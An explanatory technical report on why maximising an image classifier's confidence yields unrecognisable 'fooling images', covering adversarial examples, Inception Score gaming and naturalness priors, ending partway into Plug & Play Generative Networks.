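# Why maximising a classifier's confidence produces unrecognisable images, and how naturalness constraints prevent it

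## What a classifier computes and how an image is optimised against it

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "lion", "school bus" or "paper towel". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set these weights by training the network on labelled photographs. The probability that a classifier assigns to a class is its confidence in that class.

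One can also use a trained classifier in reverse, by choosing a class, say "lion", and searching for the image that the classifier assigns to that class with the highest confidence. With an ordinary classifier and no other restriction, the search tends to produce an image that looks like static to people but that the classifier labels a lion with near certainty. Adding a naturalness constraint, which favours realistic images, often produces recognisable parts of a lion, and sometimes a whole one.

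### Images, logits and probabilities

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue). Many classifiers take images of 224 × 224 pixels, so one image is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. We can scale each number to lie between 0 and 1 and treat the image as a single point x in a space of 150,528 dimensions. That space contains every possible image of that size. Photographs fill very little of it, and choosing all the numbers at random almost always produces static.

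The layers of the network turn x into one raw score per class, called a logit and written z_c for class c. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula converts them into probabilities:

p(c|x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the classes j on the list. If there are three classes with logits 5, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities come to about 94%, 5% and 2%. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a logit that leads all the others by about 16 is enough for 99.99% confidence.

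Because the probabilities always sum to one, a standard classifier has no output that means "none of these". The closest it can come is to spread the probability almost evenly over its classes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes that even spread as the desirable output for an image that belongs to no class. Whether a classifier produces it depends on its training.

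*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced the network later known as AlexNet, which much of the early work in this area relied on. It has 60 million weights and took about a week to train on two graphics processors. The training data came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose commonly used version has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, the training procedure computes a loss, −log p(correct label|x), which is near zero when the classifier is confident in the right label and large when it is confident in a wrong one. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with more photographs.

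All of the training signal therefore comes from labelled photographs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes a network trained this way as representing a conditional distribution of the label given the input. This distribution gives the probability of each label for a given image, but not how likely the image is to occur. The loss also has no term for static or anything else in the space between photographs. The weights still determine an output for every point there, but only as a by-product of fitting the photographs.

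### Changing the pixels instead of the weights

Training relies on the network being differentiable, which makes it possible to calculate how a tiny change in any weight would change the output. The same calculation, called backpropagation, also works for changes to the input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) notes that optimising an image this way resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed at their trained values while the image changes. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2009 as activation maximisation, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the same update rule.

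The unconstrained problem is to maximise log p(c|x) over all images x with pixel values between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent on the image works as follows.

1. Choose a class c and a starting image x, usually random noise or a plain grey.
2. Run the classifier on x and compute log p(c|x).
3. Compute the gradient, ∇ log p(c|x). This is a list of 150,528 derivatives, one for each number in the image, and each derivative is the rate at which log p(c|x) rises as that number rises.
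4. Move the image a small distance in that direction: x ← x + η ∇ log p(c|x), where η is the step size.
5. Clip the result, so that any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the confidence reaches a target or after a set number of steps.

Clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 so that a screen can display the image. It doesn't make the image look like a photograph, because static also has pixel values in that range.

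The starting image and the number of steps vary. Simonyan and colleagues began with an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) began with the average image plus very faint noise. The optimisation takes hundreds or thousands of steps. The teaching code in Fleuret's *Optimizing inputs* uses 250, and *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 for most of its pictures. The procedure finds a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, which may not be the best image overall. It requires access to the weights. Without them, one can still search by trial and error, for example by mutating images at random and keeping those that score higher.

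There is a choice of what to maximise, and practitioners have disagreed about it. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit z_c. Their reason was that p(c|x) can rise simply because the logits of the other classes fall, which need not make the image any more like class c, and when they tried the probability the pictures were worse. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from logits, but they mention another possible reason, namely that the softmax is hard to optimise through. The derivatives give this some support:

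∇p(c|x) = p(c|x) × (∇z_c − Σ_j p(j|x) ∇z_j)

∇log p(c|x) = ∇z_c − Σ_j p(j|x) ∇z_j

At the start of a search against a classifier with 1,000 classes, p(c|x) may be around 0.001. The gradient of p(c|x) is p(c|x) times the gradient of log p(c|x), so it is about a thousand times smaller, and each step barely changes the image. Maximising log p(c|x) instead removes that factor.

Maximising the logit may not make the intended class the classifier's top prediction. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) observe in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that an image with a high logit for "hartebeest" is likely to have a high one for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. They recommend maximising log p(c|x), which worked well in their experiments and has a clear probabilistic meaning. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent formula and saw no improvement over the raw probability.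 The choice of objective affects the quality of the images, but none of these three objectives measures whether x looks real.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input built to make a model give an answer that people would call wrong. There are two quite different ways to build an adversarial image.

One way to optimise an image against a classifier is to start from a photograph. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", took an image x that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that made the network assign x + r to a chosen wrong class, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They made AlexNet classify a variety of photographs as "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, which is hardly visible. In an example from his lecture, Fleuret ran gradient ascent on AlexNet's loss for a photograph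 of a Weimaraner, a breed of dog. The network labelled the image "Labrador retriever" after two steps, "brush kangaroo" after five, and "sundial" from the seventh onwards. The total change was about 1% of the image's magnitude. He also drew 1,000 random changes twice as large as an adversarial one, and none of them altered the label. An adversarial change fools the network because of its direction, which a random search would almost never find.

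The other way is to start from noise, a grey image or an average image and change it until the classifier is confident. Nguyen and colleagues called the results "fooling images" in 2014, after reaching 99.99% confidence with images that people mostly could not recognise. Goodfellow and colleagues use an older name, "rubbish class" examples, for inputs that a person would not assign to any of the classifier's classes.

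*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines adversarial examples as natural-looking inputs that lie close to a real image, which excludes fooling images. This report uses the term for both because the same gradient produces them. The altered photograph of the dog still looks like a photograph and has a correct label, which the classifier no longer gives, whereas a fooling image doesn't look like a photograph and has no correct label on the list. An image can therefore look natural without showing the class that the classifier assigns to it, so a constraint that only keeps the search near real images could, in principle, produce a clear picture of a dog labelled "sundial".

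### Why people run this optimisation

Researchers often optimise an image to strongly activate a chosen part of a network, in order to learn what that part responds to. This is called feature visualisation. They could look through real photographs instead, but if a unit responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch, one cannot tell from that photograph whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues optimised images until a captioning network gave the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images showed branches but no birds. When they removed the bird from a real photograph with an image editor, the network's caption still included a bird. The method can also expose bugs. When they trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels in the wrong order, the optimised images had the wrong colours. Accuracy figures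 alone might not have revealed the channel error.

A second use is to generate pictures. If the search changes the input of an image generator rather than the pixels, a classifier can steer the generator towards a class that the generator was not specifically trained to produce.

People also optimise images to test or attack classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that an attacker might get past a face or voice recognition system with what looks or sounds like noise to bystanders, or mislead an image search engine with a background pattern that visitors do not notice. Static is a good result for such an attacker, perhaps the best one. It is nearly useless to people who want a picture of a lion or want to know what a network has learned about lions, and these users developed most of the constraints.

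### The constrained problem

Fleuret explains the need for a constraint by analogy with human height. Hardly any man is three metres tall, but we would be more confident that a person was a man if we knew they were three metres tall than if they were two. Maximising the probability of "man" given height therefore moves towards heights that no man has. An image that maximises p(c|x) can be improbable for the same reason, even among images of class c.

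The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty:

maximise log p(c|x) − λR(x)

Here R(x) is meant to be small for natural images and large for unnatural ones. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values after subtracting the average image, which discourages extreme colours. Total variation, another common choice, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages static. Fleuret's penalty measures fine detail at several scales. These are all rough measures of naturalness. A blank grey rectangle has a total variation of zero, lower than that of any real photograph, so R alone cannot pick out natural images.

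λ sets how much log-probability the search will give up for a given reduction in R. With λ = 0, the search is unconstrained. With a very large λ, the classifier has little influence, and the search returns whatever image minimises R, such as the grey rectangle. Between these extremes, the balance depends on how confident the classifier already is. Raising the confidence from 0.1% to 90% adds about 6.8 to log p(c|x), whereas raising it from 90% to 99.99% adds only about 0.1, so once the classifier is fairly confident, even a weak penalty can determine how the image changes. A logit has no such upper limit, so the same λ can have a quite different effect when the search maximises a logit instead. In the 2014 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, moving the image 1% of the way towards the average at each step, which amounts to a squared-pixel penalty, made the results more recognisable and lowered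 the average confidence to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, though some of the pictures were clearer.

Some methods constrain the image without an explicit penalty, by blurring it after each step or by shifting and rotating it slightly before computing the gradient. Others search only among images that a trained generator can produce, which corresponds to making R infinite for all other images. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum from no constraint to a search through real photographs.

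Researchers disagree about why maximising confidence alone produces unrecognisable images. Some say the objective lacks an image prior, p(x), which models how probable an image is regardless of its class. Others blame the classifier and see its confidence on unfamiliar images as a defect that better training or a different design should remove. Still others blame the search, because changing pixels independently favours fine, noisy patterns, and think a better choice of coordinates or steps could produce recognisable images with the same classifier.

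## What comes out when only confidence is maximised

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that two well-known classifiers would assign to each of their classes with high confidence. One was LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It was trained on 60,000 greyscale images from the MNIST dataset, each 28 × 28 pixels, and misclassified 0.94% of the test set. The other was a publicly available copy of AlexNet, whose top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs. That was a respectable result for its time, given that there were 1,000 possible classes, many of them dog breeds.

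Nguyen and colleagues "had hoped the resultant images would be recognizable", though their study is now famous for its unrecognisable ones. Their hope was reasonable, because one of their search methods had already produced pictures that both people and AlexNet could name.

### Three ways of searching

Two of the three searches used evolution instead of gradients. The evolutionary algorithm stored the highest-confidence image so far for each class. At each step it picked one of these images at random, mutated it and ran the classifier on the result. If the new image scored higher than the stored image for any class, it replaced that image. A mutated copy of one class's image could therefore become the stored image for another class.

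The first version evolved raw pixels, starting from random noise. Each pixel value initially had a 10% chance of mutating, and this rate halved every 1,000 generations. Within 50 generations, every run against LeNet had produced images that looked like static but that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. Its images had 256 × 256 pixels with three values each, and the score was averaged over ten crops of the image, so a pattern had to work in several positions. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%.

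The second version evolved patterns, each drawn by a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour. Evolution altered the network's structure and weights. The network was built from simple functions, so one mutation could change the whole picture in an orderly way. For example, passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and passing the vertical coordinate through a sine wave repeats a motif down the image. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had been breeding images of this kind for years by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Some of the results looked like real objects, and AlexNet's top label for them was often related to the name the breeder had given. The search could therefore produce pictures that both people and AlexNet recognised.

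When the search selected images by the classifier's confidence instead of human taste, it produced abstract strokes and bars that LeNet classified with 99.99% confidence after a few generations. On AlexNet, the median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, a quarter as many as the raw-pixel search had used. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs, which was 60.3% across the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set and 86.7% across those AlexNet labelled correctly. People would not have assigned most of the evolved patterns to the class, yet the patterns scored about as high as correctly labelled photographs, so a high score was no evidence that the image was a photograph.

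The third search was the gradient ascent that brought AlexNet to 99.99%, and its images resembled neither the static nor the patterns. Because AlexNet reached that confidence once the search could use its gradient, the 21.59% is weak evidence that a large network trained on over a million photographs resists static. Much of the apparent resistance probably came from the weakness of random mutation, and some from the ten crops.

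### Parts without the object

Someone who knows which class a patterned image was assigned to can often see why. The image for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Images that LeNet classified as the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those it classified as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

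Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that the search needs only features that distinguish the class from the others on the list. If few other classes contain a grid of small buttons, the grid alone is strong evidence for "remote control" over the other 999 classes. The outline of the device, its thickness and the table it lies on might add little. A person would notice at once if they were missing, but p(c|x) can be close to 1 without them.

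Many of the images also repeated one motif. That could have been a side effect of the sine waves, so the researchers removed some of the copies by hand and ran AlexNet again. In many cases its confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. Simonyan and colleagues had seen similar repetition in images made by gradient ascent, where features such as a fox's ears appeared several times. A network that had learned the overall structure of a fox should become less confident when extra ears are added, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that these networks tend to learn low-level and middle-level features instead. The evidence for this is modest, since it rests on a small drop in confidence for images that they edited themselves, but it is consistent with how the images look.

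Separate runs of evolution also found quite different images for the same class, so many kinds of image could get high confidence for it. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that a classifier has to divide the entire space of images among its classes, and the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the part that the training photographs occupy. An image far inside the region's boundary can get very high confidence without being near any photograph.

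### Whether a second network agrees

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether each network learns its own peculiar features, in which case another network should not confidently classify an image evolved against the first. They trained pairs of networks with the same design and data, differing only in their random starting weights. They then evolved patterned images against each network and showed them to the other.

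Two ImageNet networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images on average, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Two digit networks agreed on 46.0%. So networks trained on the same photographs share a good part of what the search exploits. High confidence carried over much less often. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the digit images. When the two ImageNet networks agreed on a label, the one that had guided the search was more confident 96.6% of the time. Agreement also fell when the networks had different designs. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet, a deeper and more accurate network, on 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and the two agreed on 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet.

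These figures suggest that combining several networks could be a defence, because their separate weaknesses might cancel. The researchers averaged the confidence of three networks with different designs (AlexNet, a close variant called CaffeNet, and GoogLeNet) and evolved images against the average. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so these images fooled all three. Averaging made the search harder but did not stop it from finding fooling images. The researchers' other defence, retraining on fooling images, helped the ImageNet network but not the digit network.

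Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found that a group of twelve networks, trained from different random starts and averaged together, still misclassified 91.1% of the digits they had altered to fool the group.

### How many small changes add up

Discriminative features explain the starfish and baseball images fairly well, but they do not obviously explain the static, in which nobody can point to a feature. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation based only on adding up the contributions of a large number of pixels.

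Here is a toy example with invented numbers. Suppose that the logit for "lion" is a plain weighted sum of the 150,528 values in the image:

z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n, with n = 150,528

Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size, ignoring the sign, is 0.001. The search starts from a flat grey image with every value at 0.5, and all 1,000 classes have equal logits there, so the probability of "lion" is 0.1%. Now raise each value that has a positive weight by 0.1, and lower each value that has a negative weight by 0.1. Every one of these changes increases the logit. An average one adds 0.0001, which is negligible, but together they add

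0.1 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 15

If the logits of the 999 other classes stay where they were, the new probability is

p = e^15 / (e^15 + 999) ≈ 99.97%

A person would see a grey image with visible grain. If the signs of the weights follow no pattern that means anything to people, the grain will have no meaningful pattern either.

If each value goes up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the logit then typically moves by about 0.1 × 0.001 × √150,528, or 0.04, nearly 400 times less than before. This is consistent with Fleuret's random changes failing to alter the label. It may also explain why evolving raw pixels against AlexNet was so slow, since random mutation has to find the helpful direction for almost 200,000 values by trial and error, whereas the gradient gives all of them at once.

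Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave almost like weighted sums, because engineers prefer nearly linear components, which are easy to train. When they moved an image of a handwritten 4 further along the signs of the gradient, the network's logits changed almost linearly, and its predictions became extreme once the image no longer resembled a digit.

Goodfellow and colleagues also fed 10,000 images of pure random noise to a digit classifier and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 50%. It did so for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, adding a single gradient step to random noise made the classifier report a chosen class 75.3% of the time, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. Because plain noise could also fool the networks, they called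 the evolutionary searches overkill, "or perhaps only needed on ImageNet", and attributed the rich geometry of the evolved patterns to the way the search generated its images.

### What the toy example leaves out

The toy example keeps the weights the same size however many pixels there are, but in practice they shrink as pixels are added. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that training usually starts from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. With four times as many pixels, the typical weight is half as large, so the total effect doubles instead of quadrupling. They proved this square-root growth for untrained networks of most common designs. In their experiments it persisted after training, though strong regularisation (a penalty during training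 on steep responses) weakened it. The weight of 0.001 used in the arithmetic above is still plausible, because the usual starting rule gives an average weight of about 0.002 for one unit connected to 150,528 inputs.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise a sharper objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. If the effect of the change grows with the number of pixels, so does the original image's score, and the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Making the classifier misread 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel at both sizes. Deep networks seem to behave differently. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested a range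 of networks on the same images at several resolutions. The higher the resolution, the less distortion it took to change the label, even to one chosen in advance. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks. Both studies concern altered pictures, whereas a search that starts from flat grey has no strong existing score to overcome, so the objection has less force for fooling images.

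Tanay and Griffin's second objection applies directly to fooling images. They built two artificial classes in which the left half of every image was noise and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turns the right half grey and then white, which produces a normal member of the other class. The small changes add up as they do in the toy example, but the result is recognisable. The accumulation argument therefore explains why high confidence is easy to reach, but not why people can't recognise the image. That depends on what the weights look like, which researchers disagree about even for simple classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the weights of a linear classifier for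 3s and 7s had no readily recognisable connection with the two digits, while Tanay and Griffin thought that very similar weights looked like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted. There is less room for disagreement about deep networks trained on ImageNet, where the changes are mostly fine-grained noise.

The toy example also holds the 999 rivals still. In a real network similar classes can rise together, like the hartebeest and the impala, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that their single-step method might work less well with more classes for this reason. Evolution may have run into the same difficulty. The patterned images scored lowest for dogs and cats, and one explanation that Nguyen and colleagues give is that ImageNet has so many similar breeds that an image can hardly score high for one and low for all the others. (Their other explanation is that AlexNet had seen more dogs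 and cats than anything else and was harder to fool about them.)

Finally, a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, unlike the gradient of a weighted sum, which is the same everywhere. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the linear account therefore has trouble explaining why attacks that recompute the gradient after every small step do much better than attacks that take one large step.

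### Static with a near-perfect quality score

Confidence also served for some years as a measure of picture quality. The Inception Score, which researchers used to compare image generators, comes entirely from the outputs of a classifier, a network called Inception v3 that was trained on ImageNet. Its formula is

IS = exp( average over images x of Σ_y p(y|x) log[ p(y|x) / p(y) ] )

where p(y) is the average prediction over all the generated images. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each single image and the images together cover all the classes evenly. With 1,000 classes it lies between 1 and 1,000.

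In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) wrote a "generator" that optimised the Inception Score directly. For each image, it started from random noise, picked the next class on the list and took 100 steps of 0.001 along the signs of the gradient of p(y|x), so no value in the image could move by more than 0.1. Its images scored 986.10. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set scored between 63 and 66, depending on the version of the network, and the best generators of the time scored around 10. When Barratt and Sharma started from an ordinary image generator's pictures instead of noise, the score reached about 900, but the pictures looked no more natural than before.

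Before optimisation, Inception v3 did not have high confidence on the random images. It spread its probability about as widely as an even split over 90 classes would. It did better than the small digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues tested, which gave high confidence to almost any noise. The optimisation produced the high confidence with only small changes to the images.

Barratt and Sharma add a one-dimensional example much like Fleuret's three-metre man, but with a perfect classifier. Two classes of numbers follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, and the classifier computes the exact probability of each class for any number. The generator with the best possible score produces only numbers infinitely far from zero, on both sides. Numbers spread evenly between −100 and 100 also score better than the real data. More accuracy would not help, because the classifier is already correct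 everywhere.

Newer networks give the same result. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient of log p(c|x) for standard networks, including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The resulting high-confidence images still looked like noise. So did the images they made for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A caption of random letters worked as well as "a photo of a bedroom".

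## The view that a model of natural images must be added

Nguyen and colleagues ended their 2014 study of fooling images with an idea they could not yet test. A classifier learns only p(c|x). If a model also learned p(x), one could discount its confidence in any image with a low p(x), and it would no longer confidently classify static as a lion. The generative models of the time, which learn to produce images or estimate how probable they are, could not handle images as large and varied as ImageNet's, but two years later some of the same researchers had a generator that could.

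On this view, the classifier may be doing its job perfectly, but the information about which images occur has to come from somewhere else.

### The missing term

Suppose that we pick an image at random from some large collection and look up its class. The probability of getting image x with class c is p(x) p(c|x), and it is also p(c) p(x|c). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives Bayes' rule in this form:

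log p(x|c) = log p(c|x) + log p(x) − log p(c)

The term on the left measures how probable the image is among images of class c. If the class is "lion", the term is high for the kind of picture that is common in a collection of lion photographs, which is roughly what someone asking for a picture of a lion wants.

On the right, log p(c|x) is the quantity that a search for confidence alone maximises. It is high when the contents of the image favour "lion" over the other classes on the list. The next term, log p(x), is high for images that are common in the collection, whatever they show, and extremely low for static. The last, log p(c), depends on how common lions are. It is the same for every image, so it has no effect on which image is best, and the gradient has only two parts:

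∇log p(x|c) = ∇log p(c|x) + ∇log p(x)

Unconstrained gradient ascent follows ∇log p(c|x) and omits ∇log p(x). Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) point out in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* that this is equivalent to following both gradients with a uniform p(x). A search without a prior therefore implicitly assumes that a grid of random colours is as likely as a photograph.

One can read a penalty in the same way. Maximising log p(c|x) − λR(x) amounts to assuming that log p(x) equals −λR(x), up to an additive constant, so every choice of R is a rough guess at which images are common.

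### Two classes on a line

Single numbers can stand in for images. Suppose that two equally common classes of numbers, as in Barratt and Sharma's example, follow bell curves centred on −1 and +1, here with a variance of 1. At any number x, the density of the second class is e^(2x) times that of the first, so a perfect classifier's confidence in the second class is

p(c|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

The classifier's confidence in the second class keeps rising as x grows. At x = 6 it is 0.999994, but the density of that class is only about 4 millionths of its peak. Roughly one draw in 3.5 million from the class would be at least that large.

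The same formula is also exactly right for another pair of classes, centred on −2 and +2, each with a variance of 2. The most typical member of the second class is now 2 instead of 1, but the perfect classifier gives the same output as before at every x. A search that uses only this output therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

Adding log p(x) to log p(c|x) puts the optimum at x = 1, the centre of the second class. Confidence there is 0.88, and it is lower still for the half of the class below 1. Typical members of the class therefore get less confidence than the classifier could give.

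In practice people rarely give the two terms equal weight. If the classifier term has weight s, the search maximises s log p(c|x) + log p(x), and setting the derivative to zero gives

x − 1 = 2(s − 1) / (1 + e^(2x))

Solving this for several weights gives the following optima.

| Weight s | Best x | Confidence | Class density there, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior only) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
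| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.45 | 0.993 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 4.35 | 0.9998 | 0.004 |

With s = 0, the optimum is halfway between the two classes, at a number that is common overall but typical of neither. Larger weights move it past the centre of the class, to numbers that are easier to tell from the other class but rarer within their own. Some users may want a moderate weight, since a slightly exaggerated lion is easy to recognise.

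The optimum moves slowly, by less than 2 when s goes from 100 to 10,000. As x grows, the classifier's pull shrinks exponentially, because confidence is already close to 1, while the prior's pull keeps growing. This slow movement depends on using the exact p(x), which nobody knows for real images. An approximation may barely pull at all, or may pull in the wrong direction, on images very unlike any photograph.

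### Penalties on pixel values

The squared-pixel penalty of Simonyan and colleagues, known as an L2 penalty, was one of the first stand-ins for p(x). It corresponds to assuming that every pixel value varies independently around the average training image, following a normal distribution. (They subtracted it from the logit instead of log p(c|x), so the match with Bayes' rule is only approximate.)

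On the line, such a crude prior works fairly well. If we replace the true p(x) with a single normal distribution of the same mean and variance, the optimum for s = 1 is about 0.74 instead of 1. For images, it leaves out almost everything that matters because it treats the pixels as unrelated. If we subtract the average image from a photograph, shuffle the remaining values at random and add the average back, the result looks like static but has exactly the same L2 penalty as the photograph. Even so, the penalty helped Simonyan and colleagues produce images with recognisable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles.

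Total variation compares neighbouring pixels, so it distinguishes a photograph from its shuffled version. It favours images made of flat patches. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) used it for a related task, finding an image that produces a given set of activations inside a network. The paper raised each local difference to a power β before adding them up. Values of β below 1 fit the statistics of real photographs better, but they made the optimised images worse, with changes concentrated at isolated points and curves. The paper settled on values above 1, which spread changes over wider regions but made the images less sharp. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) combined total variation with a penalty on extreme values and also applied the pair to activation maximisation.

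The methods that blur the image at every step change the procedure instead of the objective:

x ← r(x) + ε ∇log p(c|x)

where r is the blur. As Nguyen and colleagues explain in their 2019 survey, r can be any operation that makes an image a little more regular, including one that has no derivative. The survey also lists methods that draw on real photographs, for example by matching the colours of small patches to patches from a dataset. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) went further and started the search from an average of similar training photographs, which gives the image a rough overall layout before the optimisation begins. Later methods match statistics of a network's internal features instead of pixel colours.

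Fleuret's multi-scale penalty is a compact example of this family. It repeatedly shrinks the image by half. At each size, it blurs the image, subtracts the blurred version from the unblurred one and sums the squares of the remaining fine detail. Because of the squaring, detail concentrated at one scale is penalised more than the same amount spread over several, which keeps the search from putting it all at the finest scale. Fleuret applied the penalty to VGG16, another ImageNet classifier. The optimised image for "king crab" had recognisable legs, along with rectangular shapes that he attributes to the plates crabs are photographed on and to the corners of chairs or tables. Large pieces of the objects appeared, but in the wrong number and without the right symmetry or relative positions.

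The survey describes the same fault in an image for "bell pepper", which showed several scattered segments of pepper instead of one whole vegetable. All these penalties work on local statistics, and three fragments of a pepper can be as smooth and as moderately coloured as one complete pepper, so the penalties do not favour the complete one. The survey leaves open whether the classifier had learned the shape of a whole pepper. Even if it had, a search that changes pixels one by one can add another patch of shiny green skin more easily than it can rearrange the image into a single object.

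### Searching the input of a generator

The next step was to have networks learn the regularities of photographs during training, so that no hand-written penalty was needed. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes networks that rebuild a photograph from the features another system has computed from it, taking about 5 milliseconds per image. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) improved on them with a generator for AlexNet's features. The paper notes that reconstructions from AlexNet's deeper layers did not look much like natural images when they relied on total variation.

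The generator's training had three objectives. Its output had to match the original photograph pixel by pixel, match it in the features that AlexNet computes, and fool a second network, the discriminator, which learned to tell generated images from photographs. The third objective comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs) and helps keep the images sharp. When Nguyen and colleagues later trained a similar generator without it, the results were blurrier.

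Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used such a generator as a naturalness constraint in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Their search changes the generator's input, a list of 4,096 numbers called a code, and the generator produces the pixels from that code.

1. Start with a random code y.
2. Run the generator to get an image, G(y).
3. Run the classifier on G(y) to get the logit of the chosen class.
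4. Compute the gradient of the logit through the classifier and then back through the generator, which shows how each number in the code affects the logit.
5. Change the code slightly in that direction, with both networks' weights fixed.
6. Clip each number to the range between 0 and three standard deviations, measured on the codes of real photographs.
7. Go back to step 2.

The objective is

maximise z_c(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005

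The penalty now applies to the code and is small. Most of the constraint comes from the generator. AlexNet takes 227 × 227 colour images, or 154,587 numbers, about 38 times as many as the code contains. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, in a way the generator has learned from photographs. Clipping also improved the images substantially, which suggests that the generator produces less natural images when its code is unlike that of any photograph.

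The images had natural colours and often showed one complete object, such as a table lamp with a shade and a base. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network captures a good deal of global structure, contrary to what they had suggested in 2014. Separate tests are needed to determine whether that structure comes from the classifier or the generator. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its target and how recognisable it was, as expected if the classifier's score does not measure naturalness.

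The results call for some caution because the researchers had no numerical measure of image quality. They tried random settings for λ, the step size and the number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images.

Whether a generator trained on photographs produced whole objects also depended on the code it used. Generators trained on the features of AlexNet's earlier layers produced repeated fragments, much like those from the pixel penalties, while generators trained on its later layers produced coherent objects. Each number in an early layer describes a small part of the image, so the search has to settle each part without information about the whole picture, such as whether it contains one robin or four. Each number in a later layer depends on the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues also mention that the early codes are much longer, which makes the search harder.

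The method's main weakness was that it produced nearly the same picture each time. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the result was nearly always a close-up of a flower against a green background, whatever the starting code. The results resembled the nine real photographs that activated the class most strongly, but lacked the variety of the other photographs in the class.

### Plug & Play Generative Networks

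*Plug & Play Generative Networks* addressed this weakness with a fuller version of Bayes' rule. Each step changes the image as follows:

x ← x + ε_1 ∇log p(x) + ε_2 ∇log p(c|x) + noise of size ε_3

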